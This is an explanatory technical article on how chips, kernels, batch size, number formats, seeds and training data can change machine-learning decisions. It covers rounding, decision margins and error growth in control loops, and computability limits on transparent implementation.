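# Hardware, Software and Training-Data Differences in Machine Learning, and Their Effect on Safety-Relevant Control

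## What a transparent algorithm should not depend on

Engineers usually describe a machine-learning system as an algorithm, a mathematical recipe that turns an input, such as a camera image or a question, into an output, such as a steering command or an answer. The recipe does not specify the chip that does the arithmetic, the programming language, how busy the server is, or which of several suitable collections of examples the system learned from. These are implementation details, meaning facts about how people build or run an algorithm that its mathematical description omits. Most of them should not affect the output. Sometimes they do, and when the output steers a vehicle or determines whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the change can affect safety.

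*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a small language model, LFM2 2.6B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. For example, one question describes a drone on a search-and-rescue flight near an airport, with a strengthening crosswind, poor satellite positioning and a 30% battery reserve, and offers seven possible actions. The team ran the same model file, with the same prompts and settings, on a Mac and on a Qualcomm robotics board. Excluding one question that was too long for the team's limits, the two machines gave different answers to 224 of 1,999 questions, or about one in nine.

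Chance does not explain the disagreements. When the team reran 20 of the disputed questions three times on each machine, every disagreement recurred. Almost none of this shows in the total scores, which were 69.3% correct on the Mac and 68.3% on the board. Only the Mac was right on 79 of the disputed questions and only the board on 59, while the two gave different wrong answers on the other 86. A second model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, gave different answers on the two machines just 56 times, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the model. The two machines also used different software to run the file, so the experiment cannot show that the chip caused the differences, and Michelson and colleagues did not trace them to any particular operation.

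### How a trained model reaches an answer

A model is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. LFM2 2.6B has about 2.6 billion of them.

Training sets the weights, which stay fixed once it ends. A program takes some examples from a data set (labeled photographs, say, or sentences with the next word hidden), runs the formula on them and measures how far the results are from the right answers. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with new batches of examples many thousands of times. The weights usually start at random values and the examples are usually shuffled, so two trainings of the same design end with different weights unless someone takes care to prevent it.

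Inference is the use of a trained model. The software turns the input into a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the software picks the highest. In a language model, the possible answers are tokens (words or pieces of words). The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Chatbots often pick at random among the high-scoring tokens to vary the text. Always picking the top token is called greedy decoding, and most experiments on implementation details use it because it removes that deliberate randomness.

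In an invented example, the drone's model gives option D a logit of 4.10 and option B a logit of 4.07. The margin, or gap between the top two logits, is 0.03. If another machine computes 4.08 for D and 4.09 for B, the answer changes from D to B, although neither logit moved by more than 0.02. Rounding after each operation can cause such differences.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) starts from the textbook picture of a language model as a fixed function, in which the same text always gives the same continuation if the weights are fixed, the arithmetic is exact and decoding is greedy. The paper then asks whether "the same input" should include the type of hardware, the software versions and the other requests the server is handling. If it should, hardly any two runs have the same input, so a guarantee that the same input gives the same output would almost never apply. Otherwise, the output must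 not depend on any of these things.

### Transparency as independence, and as knowledge

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025), in *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, base their definition of transparency on the stricter reading. They call an implementation transparent when putting an algorithm on a given kind of computer does not change the function that the algorithm computes. Their motive is partly legal. Under proposed AI rules, legislators, operators, users and the people affected should be able to see the factors behind an algorithm's decision, which they could not do if one of those factors were hidden in the machine.

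The paper makes this requirement exact for digital computers. No computer can store all the digits of π, so it works from a representation. A representation of a number x is a sequence of fractions r₀, r₁, r₂, … with |rₖ − x| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ at every step k. The same number has many representations. For π, one is 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141, … and another is 4, 3.2, 3.15, 3.142, …. An implementation is transparent if any two representations of the same input lead to outputs that represent the same result. The result then depends on x alone, and not on "its specific representation and other factors". A program that only checked whether the first term exceeded 3.5 would not be transparent, because it would answer no for the first sequence and yes for the second, although both represent π. The requirement also applies to constants in the formula. If the function is f(x) = ax + b, the result must not depend on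 how the machine represents a and b. In a neural network, the weights correspond to a and b.

The formal definition covers only ways of writing down real numbers on an idealized machine, so it leaves out differences in chips or server load. Chips and programming languages come in under the phrase "other factors" and in the surrounding argument, where Boche and colleagues point out that an implementation's capabilities depend on both. Still, it is natural to extend the definition to real equipment. A model's execution stack is the hardware, drivers, libraries, compiler and serving software that together run it. If d(x, w, e) is the decision on input x with weights w and execution stack e, then transparency requires at least that d(x, w, e) = d(x, w, e′) for every input and every pair of stacks e and e′. The original definition is stricter because it concerns the whole outcome, not just the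 final choice. In the drone test, the equality failed on 224 inputs.

Boche and colleagues treat transparency as a minimum requirement. An implementation can meet the definition of transparency and still be wrong every time, so they also require the algorithm to preserve the problem's true relation between input and output. In deep learning, that relation may be unknown, and training estimates it from an imperfect data set.

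In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel uses "transparency" differently, to mean what people can know about a system. She describes three forms, each of which can exist without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Her hardware example is a telescope on a balloon, where cosmic rays flip stored bits and corrupt the data, a fault nobody could find by reading the code.

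A system can be transparent in one of these two senses but not the other. An operator who records every chip, driver and library version has good run transparency in Creel's sense, even if the answer changes with each of them. If the implementation satisfies Boche and colleagues' definition, much of that record is unnecessary for explaining the answer. If the answer does depend on the hardware and software, the record is the fallback for explaining it.

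Creel illustrates structural opacity with the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe. She writes that its scientists implemented one model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS (written in C) and CAMB (in Fortran), and discovered coding errors when they compared the results. In the original paper, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, Krause, Eifler and colleagues (2017) instead compared two analysis pipelines, CosmoSIS, which calls CAMB, and CosmoLike, which calls CLASS. They found coding errors in early rounds of comparison, but do not place those errors inside CAMB or CLASS. The differences in later rounds came from numerical choices, such as the accuracy of integrals and the interpolation of look-up tables. In either account, it took an independent implementation to expose the coding errors, which rerunning the same code could have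 reproduced.

### The catalogue

*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) lists 41 choices that can lead a machine-learning experiment to a false conclusion, from misused statistics to dead web links. *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021) lists seven items, including seed, software versions, hardware and data. The table below includes only the items that concern building and running the model, and adds some that matter when a server handles many requests.

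| Detail | Where it enters | Does the algorithm's description mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Training and inference | No |
| Number of chips sharing the work | Training and inference | No |
| Number format (how many bits hold each number) | Training and inference | Usually not; the mathematics assumes exact numbers |
| Batch size (how many inputs the machine processes together) | Training and inference | Yes for training, where it is a setting; no for inference, where it depends on server load |
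| Kernel and library version | Training and inference | No |
| Compiler | Training and inference | No |
| Programming language and framework | Training and inference | No |
| Input preparation (decoding, resizing, splitting text into tokens) | Training and inference | In part |
| Seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) | Training; also inference, if the model picks tokens at random | It calls for random numbers without fixing them |
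| Order of the training data | Training | It calls for shuffling without fixing the order |
| Choice of training set | Training | It calls for data, and often leaves open which |

The makers of the tools acknowledge many of these differences. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official guidance for a widely used machine-learning framework, does not guarantee completely reproducible results across releases or platforms. Even with identical seeds, results may differ between a CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, and a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. NVIDIA, the main maker of such GPUs, does not guarantee bit-identical results (equal in every stored digit) from one of its mathematical libraries when the chip architecture or the number of parallel threads changes. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* states that the same routine with the same inputs may give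 slightly different results from one run to the next.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. According to PyTorch, a library may time several kernels for the same operation and keep the fastest, and noise in the timing can change which one it picks from one day to the next, even on the same machine. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and merely running the compiler again can change the program's output. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) tested this on AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them and ranks several candidate structures. Recompiling the unchanged program altered the top-ranked structure in 7.3% of predictions on one NVIDIA GPU, and in none on two generations of Google's TPU chips.

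At inference, batch size can depend on how many requests other users send. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a trial with one fixed prompt and greedy decoding. When the server processed the prompt in a batch of 8 identical copies, the output diverged at the 58th token from the output produced when the prompt ran alone. In batches of 32 and 128, it did not diverge. A trial with one prompt shows only that batch size can change the output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size in three number formats. They found that greedy decoding does not guarantee the same output across these combinations, and they recommend the 32-bit format to anyone who wants to reproduce a result.

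Input preparation happens before the model runs. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a test in which five phones classified the same stored photographs. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other but not with the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The likely cause was how the operating systems decoded JPEG files, since the decoded images already differed between the two groups.

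### What should never matter, what people leave to chance, and what should matter

Not every row should be held to the same standard. An algorithm's behavior should never depend on the chip, number of chips, kernel, library, compiler, language or framework. Nobody chooses a compiler, for example, to influence whether a drone turns back. Batch size at inference shouldn't matter either, because the right answer to one customer's question doesn't depend on what other customers ask. Nor should it matter which JPEG decoder a phone uses.

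Number format only partly belongs in this group, because storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16, a form of quantization, changes the weights themselves, and engineers do it knowingly to save memory. The loss of accuracy varies by model. On the Mac, Michelson and colleagues found that quantization lowered accuracy by 1.25 percentage points for LFM2 2.6B and 8.20 points for Qwen2.5 3B. An engineer who quantizes a model has chosen a somewhat different function, and ought to test the quantized model separately.

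People leave the random seed and data order to chance. The algorithm's description asks for random starting weights and shuffled examples, so many different trained models would all count as faithful results. Fixing the seed selects one of them and helps an engineer reproduce it later, but gives no reason to prefer it. Gundersen and colleagues caution that an outcome can repeat on every run without being robust. As Pazienza puts it for AlphaFold 3, the seed fixes the random numbers but not the arithmetic that follows. If a safety-relevant decision changes with the seed, the data and training method did not determine it.

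A model's output has to depend on its training data, since the model learns its function from that data. But two equally suitable data sets should lead to the same decisions. Two samples of the same size might qualify if they come from the same population and the same people collect and label them by the same rules. To compare them, an engineer trains one model on each and measures the share of inputs on which the models disagree, known as churn. Retraining on unchanged data with a new seed also produces churn, so the engineer has to measure that as a baseline. Any churn the change of data adds beyond the baseline is due to which sample happened to be used.

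The condition that the data sets be "equally suitable" is important but hard to check. Gundersen and colleagues list several ways in which similar-looking data sets differ: photographers tend to centre their subjects, human labellers disagree, and a model fitted to one region may not work in another. They also cite work in which algorithms generalized poorly even to data sets that researchers had rebuilt from the same source populations. When two data sets differ like this, some churn may be a proper response to different evidence. Randomly splitting a single data set avoids most of this problem, though each model then learns from less data.

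### Repeating a run, matching another machine, being right

People arguing about reproducibility often conflate three properties: getting an identical result when one machine repeats a run, getting the same result on a different machine, and getting the correct result. Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, borrow terms from analytical chemistry for the first two. Repeatability means getting the same result when the same laboratory repeats a procedure with the same equipment, and reproducibility means getting it in a different laboratory. In computing, the hardware and software take the place of the laboratory.

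By that standard, the drone models' results were repeatable but not reproducible. Michelson and colleagues repeated 40 questions for each model. Each machine gave identical scores for the seven options every time, but the two machines' results still differed on half of those questions. NVIDIA makes the same distinction for one of its summing routines, where a "run-to-run" setting ensures the same value on every run on a single GPU but allows a different value on another GPU. Some operations are not always repeatable. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes one that, when its input contains repeated index numbers, is deterministic on NVIDIA hardware but produced three different outputs over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

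Matching outputs do not show that a system is working correctly or well. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) ran two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with greedy decoding and got the same text token for token, but text produced this way can still be repetitive or bland. A mismatch between machines, however, is sometimes a symptom of a real fault. Coakley and colleagues trained three small models five times each in 13 hardware and four software environments, 780 runs in all, with settings meant to make every run deterministic. Accuracy on two of the tasks varied by more than 6% between environments. On one of these, a language task, they traced the variation on GPUs to a bug in an NVIDIA library. NVIDIA had fixed the bug in June 2021, but official software packages from July 2022 still contained it.

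Whether two results count as the same also depends on the tolerance chosen, which can decide how alarming a finding looks. Pazienza used three tolerances: bit-identical output, the same top-ranked structure, and the same success or failure in placing the bound molecule correctly. Moving AlphaFold 3 between two generations of TPU changed the top-ranked structure in 18.0% of 300 predictions. Changes of platform switched the top-ranked placement between correct and incorrect in only 3.3% to 3.7% of cases, compared with about 10% for a new seed. The contrast is sharper in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), where one language model ran on two GPUs. Its output differed in about 58% of calls, but none of the nine research conclusions that the study rechecked changed. Those conclusions rest on averages over many calls, in which individual changes can cancel out. A controller acts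 on each output individually, so the number of changed decisions and what each change would cause the machine to do are more relevant to safety.

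## How a rounding difference becomes a different decision

Two machines with the same weights and input can compute different logits, though the differences are usually tiny. Neither machine can store most real numbers exactly, so each rounds after almost every operation, and the rounding depends on how the machine orders and groups the operations. Whether a difference changes a decision depends on how close the decision was. When outputs feed back into inputs, it also depends on whether the difference grows or shrinks.

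### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that places the point. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, so it can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above that, the numbers it can hold are 2 apart, so it cannot store 16,777,217 exactly.

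Suppose a program computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision. The addition should give 16,777,217, but single precision cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0. If the program computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, and the result is 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that, unlike in exact addition, the grouping of the terms can change the result. Using more digits only moves the problem to larger numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that double precision gets the first sum right, but the order matters again at 2⁵³.

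AI models mostly use formats with far fewer digits, because shorter numbers are quicker to move and multiply. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) gives the digits and largest values below, and the gaps follow from the digits.

| Format | Bits | Significant binary digits | Gap between neighbors just above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 64 | 53 | 0.0000000000000002 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
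| Single precision | 32 | 24 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Half precision | 16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 0.125 | 448 |

In bfloat16, which many language models use, adding an ordinary small number to a larger one can leave the larger one unchanged. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to the next available value, 1.0078. If the 1 comes earlier, each small number is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. In single precision, both orders give the same bits.

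### Why chips add in different orders

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) filled a 100 × 100 matrix with 0.01 and used two NVIDIA GPUs to add up the squares of its entries. The exact sum is 1. The A100 returned 0.9999999403953552 and the newer H100 returned 0.9999990463256836, which are one step and 16 steps below 1 in single precision. They explain that the software selected a different kernel for each chip, and that the kernels grouped the intermediate results differently.

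A GPU adds a long list of numbers quickly by splitting it among many threads, which add their shares at the same time and then combine the partial sums. To add eight numbers, one kernel might compute ((a+b)+(c+d)) + ((e+f)+(g+h)) and another ((a+e)+(b+f)) + ((c+g)+(d+h)). *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a tree whose shape depends on the number of threads and on how many numbers each thread holds. Engineers choose those settings for speed, but the settings also determine how the sum is rounded.

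The fastest settings vary from chip to chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same tuning search for nine matrix shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search selected the same settings on all three chips for only three shapes. The team also ran seven fixed test multiplications through NVIDIA's own library in 32-bit arithmetic. The A100 and the L40S gave different bits on all seven, although differences among the three chips were at most about five millionths of the size of the output. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the matrix circuits of the A100 and the L40S behave identically in the formats they share, so the differences between those two chips probably come from how the additions were grouped.

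The shape of the input also affects the choice of kernel, so other people's requests in the same batch can change an answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran texts through a small language model on one GPU, first alone and then in batches. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions, while a batch of 32 changed none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed anything, so a test at that length alone would have missed the effect.

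Even with the same order of work, chips can differ in the arithmetic itself. Most of the multiplication in a modern model runs on matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores). Such a unit multiplies several pairs of numbers, finds the largest product, and shifts the others to line up their binary points with it. It discards any digits that fall off the end and then adds everything in one go. Khattak and Mikaitis worked out the details by feeding the chips specially designed inputs, building a software model of each unit, and correcting the model until it matched the chip bit for bit on millions of random inputs. For 16-bit inputs with 32-bit results, they found:

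| Chip | Products added at once | Binary places kept while adding |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 |

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests and likewise found that the A100's generation adds 16 products in two stages of eight, while the H100's generation adds them in one stage.

The table implies that some sums must differ between chips. For example, adding four products of 2⁻²⁵ each to 1 gives exactly 1 + 2⁻²³, which single precision can hold. The H100 returns this total because it keeps 25 binary places, while the A100 and V100 drop each small product during the shift and return 1. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) also reports significant differences between how AMD's and NVIDIA's matrix units evaluate such sums.

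### What the IEEE 754 standard fixes

IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, specifies the result of each individual operation. If two compliant chips add the same two numbers in the same format with the same rounding rule, they return the same bits.

The standard does not fix the order in which a program adds a long list of numbers, so two programs can obey it at every step and still get different sums. Badash and colleagues illustrate this in half precision with 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the first two and then the 1 gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because −65503 rounds to −65504.

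Most matrix units do not follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, though the double-precision units in the A100 and H100 do. According to Khattak and Mikaitis, compliance would require relatively expensive circuitry to round after every addition, which chip makers may not think worthwhile when AI models tolerate rounding errors. When the V100 introduced matrix units in 2017, no standard covered arithmetic that mixes low- and high-precision numbers. A newer industry specification from the Open Compute Project defines some of the short formats but not how chips should calculate with them.

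A GPU's ordinary circuits, which handle one multiplication and addition at a time, also follow the standard. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that use only those circuits and always add in the same order for a given matrix shape. All seven of their test multiplications gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. This is good evidence that results differ between the chips because of the order of addition and the matrix units' arithmetic, at least for this operation.

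### The margin condition

Let ε be the largest amount by which any logit differs between two machines. Suppose that on the first machine the winning option has logit a and a rival has logit b. On the second machine, the winner's logit is at least a − ε and the rival's is at most b + ε, so the winner stays ahead if a − b > 2ε. The runner-up is the closest rival, so the decision cannot change if the winner's margin over the runner-up exceeds 2ε.

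In the invented drone example, no logit moved by more than 0.02, so any margin above 0.04 would have kept the answer the same. The margin was only 0.03, and the answer changed from D to B. If D had started at 4.10 and B at 4.00, the margin would have been 0.10. In the worst case, D would then fall to 4.08 and B rise to 4.02, and D would still have the higher logit.

A decision with a margin below 2ε can flip, but it doesn't have to. If D and B both rise by 0.02, the gap between them stays the same. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state that, leaving aside exact ties, the decision changes if and only if some rival gains more on the original winner than the gap that separated them. They also note that the 2ε rule is conservative in practice. A language model has tens of thousands of logits, and the one that moves most is rarely one of the top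 two.

The margin needed to keep a decision from changing depends on whether the error figure describes one logit or the gap between two. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty train models to keep a margin of twice the measured noise, reasoning that one logit may fall while the other rises. But they measured noise as the change in the gap, which already includes both movements, so the doubling is extra caution. The doubled margin still doesn't guarantee the same decision, because they use the 99.9th percentile of the noise. One change in a thousand is larger than that, and could be more than twice as large.

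Rounding affects every input, so the size of the error does little to predict which decisions will flip. Du and colleagues ran a small language model, TinyLlama, on 100 school mathematics problems in bfloat16 and again in half precision. The two texts diverged on 59 problems. The error inside the model, measured just before the last layer that produces the logits, was about the same whether the texts diverged (1.02) or agreed (1.14). The margin was 0.039 where they diverged and 5.733 where they agreed. The condition for a flip already requires a small margin, so the more informative result is that the error at the point of divergence was no larger than usual. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found flips concentrated at small margins when they changed only the batch size. In one of their tests, all 62 flips occurred where the margin was below 0.05, and none of the 31,235 positions with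 larger margins flipped.

Short number formats also create ties. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20, and the software picks between them by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first on the list. In 30 of Du and colleagues' 59 diverging cases, the top two bfloat16 logits were exactly equal. Yuan and colleagues show a near-tie from a bfloat16 run. On one setup, the model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The ratio of two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so the lead on the first setup corresponds to a difference of about 0.125, which matches one bfloat16 step for logits of this size. Losing that step was enough to change the word.

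The number of decisions that flip therefore depends on both the size of the errors and the number of near-ties. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small random errors. If each logit receives an independent error with standard deviation σ, the share of decisions that flip is about ρσ/√π, where ρ is the density of margins close to zero. In a made-up example, 4% of decisions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so ρ is 0.4, and σ is 0.01. About 0.23% of decisions would then flip. Halving either the errors or the number of near-ties would halve the flips.

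Real rounding errors are not independent, however, and errors that push two logits the same way cancel in the gap between them. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) compared multiplications done alone and in a batch. A statistical model that assumed independent errors predicted flips in 1.36% of cases in bfloat16, but none occurred in 10,000 trials. The matrices were random, so the size of the overestimate may differ in trained models.

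The condition is most useful when ε is small, but some implementation details make ε large. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran each in many different ways. When only the arithmetic changed, labels changed only where the top two classes were nearly tied. When the software padded the text with a different number of blanks, some models also changed labels they had assigned with confidence. In those models the padding shifted the position number of every real word, so the model received a different input, and a wide margin offers little protection against that.

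### How one changed token affects a text

A chatbot chooses its answer one token at a time, and a rounding difference can flip each choice. If every token flips with probability p, independently of the rest, an answer of n tokens stays the same with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an invented but plausible rate of p = 0.001, an answer of 100 tokens diverges with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The probability rises to about 63% for 1,000 tokens and nearly 100% for 10,000. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured higher flip rates, from 0.3% to 1.3%, when the batch size varied.

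This calculation's weak point is its assumption that tokens flip independently, since some answers contain many near-ties and others hardly any. Suppose half of all answers have a flip rate of 0.002 per token and the other half never flip. The average rate is still 0.001, but only about 43% of 1,000-token answers would diverge. These percentages describe a collection of different prompts, not the chance that a user who resubmits one prompt sees a new answer, because the same kernels on the same chip often produce exactly the same rounding errors each time.

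Yuan and colleagues write that small numerical errors accumulate as a model generates a long answer, but Chu and colleagues looked for such a build-up and did not find one. A language model stores a set of numbers for each token it has processed, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Chu and colleagues compared these numbers between a batched run and a reference run. In all five models, the difference stayed flat up to the first changed token and then jumped. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one set of stored numbers was then 41 times further from the reference than before.

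One explanation is that picking a token discards most of the rounding error. If "know" has the highest score, the same word goes into the next step whether it leads by 0.125 or by 3. A longer answer is more likely to diverge because there are more chances for a flip, even if the error at each step stays the same size. Chu and colleagues also tried correcting the token and its stored numbers wherever a flip occurred. In the four models they tested this way, an average of 0.9 to 2.4 corrections per answer kept the whole text identical to the reference.

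After an uncorrected flip, the two runs continue different texts, and nothing forces them to converge again. They may still reach the same conclusion. In Du and colleagues' test, the texts were identical for only 41 of the 100 problems, but the final number was the same for 58.

### How errors grow or shrink in a closed loop

A car that steers by camera works in a closed loop, because each steering command changes the car's position and so changes the next image. A rounding difference in one command can therefore alter the input used to compute the next. The rates and distances here are invented for illustration.

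Suppose two identical cars run the same model on different chips, and their positions differ by 10⁻⁶ meters, a thousandth of a millimeter. If the difference grows by 10% with each decision, it is 10⁻⁶ × 1.1ⁿ meters after n decisions. It passes 1 meter when n exceeds ln(10⁶)/ln(1.1), or about 144.95, so at the 145th decision. At ten decisions a second, that takes 14.5 seconds. More precise arithmetic that made the initial difference a thousand times smaller would delay this by only 73 decisions, to the 218th.

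A well-designed controller steers back toward the intended path, so differences between the cars shrink. Suppose the feedback removes 10% of the difference at each step, while rounding adds a new difference of at most d. If eₜ is the difference after t steps, then eₜ₊₁ ≤ 0.9eₜ + d. If the cars start with no difference, the upper bound on eₜ rises from d to 1.9d to 2.71d and so on, but stays below d(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d. With d at 10⁻⁶ meters, the cars never differ by more than a hundredth of a millimeter, however long they drive. The case that ends in a crash starts from the same rounding error, so the different outcome is due to the feedback.

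Both calculations assume that a small change in the input produces a small change in the command. A discrete switch breaks that assumption. Suppose the car brakes fully whenever it estimates that an obstacle is less than 10 meters away. If one chip computes 9.999999 meters and the other computes 10.000001, only the car with the first chip brakes. The difference entering the loop is now a full application of the brakes, so a bound based on a d of one millionth no longer applies.

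Rounding to a whole number can turn a tiny error into a whole step. If a robot arm can move to 256 numbered positions, 127.4999 becomes position 127 and 127.5001 becomes position 128. A tiny error can also change which token is chosen, or whether a gripper that can only open or close does one or the other. Most of the time, these operations remove small errors, since 127.2000 and 127.2001 both become 127. Inputs only occasionally lie close enough to a boundary for a tiny error to change the result.

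The margin condition also applies to a threshold, but the safe distance is ε rather than 2ε because the threshold is fixed and only one of the two numbers being compared can move. In the loop that shrinks errors, the accumulated difference stays below 10d, so the two cars take the same side of every switch as long as the quantity being tested stays more than 10d from the threshold. Once they take different sides, the bound fails. If the cars end up half a meter apart, feedback that removes 10% of the difference per step needs 38 steps to bring them back within a centimeter, assuming they meet no other switch on the way. At ten decisions a second, that takes almost four seconds, and a car that has failed to brake may crash before then.

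## What has been proved about guarantees on real computers

A rule that switches actions at a threshold, such as braking a car when an obstacle is less than 10 meters away, causes problems even on an ideal computer that makes no rounding errors. Mathematicians study such limits using the Turing machine, the standard idealized digital computer, which has unlimited time and memory. Other researchers study programs that prove facts about a particular neural network, and ask whether those facts still hold when the network runs on a real chip.

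### How a computer handles a number with endless digits

A Turing machine calculates exactly with fractions, so it represents π by a program that takes a number k and returns a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of π. To compute 8π to within 2⁻¹⁰, the machine runs this program with k = 13, because multiplying by 8 also multiplies the error by 8.

An input x is computable if a program can approximate it to any desired accuracy. A function f is Borel-Turing computable if a single Turing machine can convert any valid sequence of approximations to any computable x into approximations to f(x) that are as accurate as the user wants. Boche and colleagues proved that a function has a transparent implementation on a Turing machine if and only if it is Borel-Turing computable.

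The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. A machine that turns every sequence that represents x into f(x) cannot give two results for the same x, so it is transparent. Conversely, a transparent implementation of f returns f(x) for every sequence that represents x, which is what Borel-Turing computability requires. The theorem is useful because mathematicians know a lot about which functions are computable.

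### Why a threshold at zero fails

Every computable function is continuous, at least on the numbers a machine can receive. To produce an output of a given accuracy, the machine reads only finitely many approximations of the input. It gives the same output for every input whose sequence of approximations starts with the same terms, so a small enough change in the input can change the correct output only slightly.

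A threshold breaks this rule. Let f(x) be 1 if x is zero or more, and 0 if x is negative. Suppose the machine receives the sequence 0, 0, 0, … for x = 0 and has to return a number within 1/4 of the right answer. It must stop reading at some point, say after 20 terms, and return a number near 1. Now let x be −2⁻³⁰, about minus one billionth. Zero is a valid approximation to x for every k up to 30, so the sequence for x can also begin with 20 zeros. The machine reads the same terms and again returns a number near 1, although the right answer is now 0. If it read 1,000 terms before stopping, it would fail in the same way for a negative number closer to zero.

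A programmer can choose how the program fails. A program that checks whether the 20th term is negative always stops, but its answer for x = 0 depends on whether that term is 0 or −2⁻²⁰, both of which are valid. This violates transparency, because the result depends on how x is represented. A program that instead keeps reading until it finds a kth term more than 2⁻ᵏ from zero is right for every nonzero input but runs forever on zero.

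This problem does not affect most of a neural network. Boche and colleagues note that a network's output is computable as long as the simple function it applies after each sum is computable, which is true of the common ones. An ideal computer could therefore calculate every logit to any accuracy. The jump occurs at the end, when the software picks the highest logit. If the top two logits differ by g, the computer can identify the higher one once it has calculated each with an error below g/4. If they are equal, no amount of accuracy is enough to determine whether they are tied or one is slightly higher. The theorem's obstacle is therefore the extreme case of a small margin, where g is zero.

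### Image reconstruction and a different kind of computer

Boche and colleagues apply their theorem to image reconstruction, as in MRI and CT scanning. A scanner often takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the data. One standard method, basis pursuit, picks an image whose pixel values have the smallest total size among those that fit the data within a set tolerance. For tolerances between 0 and 1/4, no Turing machine can do this for every possible measurement setup, so no transparent implementation exists. The result holds even for bounded inputs and for problems that mathematicians normally consider well behaved.

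A Blum-Shub-Smale machine, another idealized computer, can solve the same task when all the numbers are real rather than complex. It stores each real number exactly and can compare two of them in one step, so it would also handle the threshold at zero with one comparison. Whether a transparent implementation exists can therefore depend on the kind of computer. Nobody knows whether engineers could build a Blum-Shub-Smale machine, since physical noise would disturb its exact numbers. In its standard form, it also cannot compute square roots. The impossibility result applies to a solver for all measurement setups, while a hospital scanner uses only a few. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower problem may have a transparent solution.

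### Classes that touch, and learning from data

*A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to classification in general. A classifier is not computable if members of one class lie arbitrarily close to members of another. Separated classes can avoid this problem. For example, if one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other those between 2 and 3, a program can classify every number in them correctly by comparing a rough approximation of it with 1.5.

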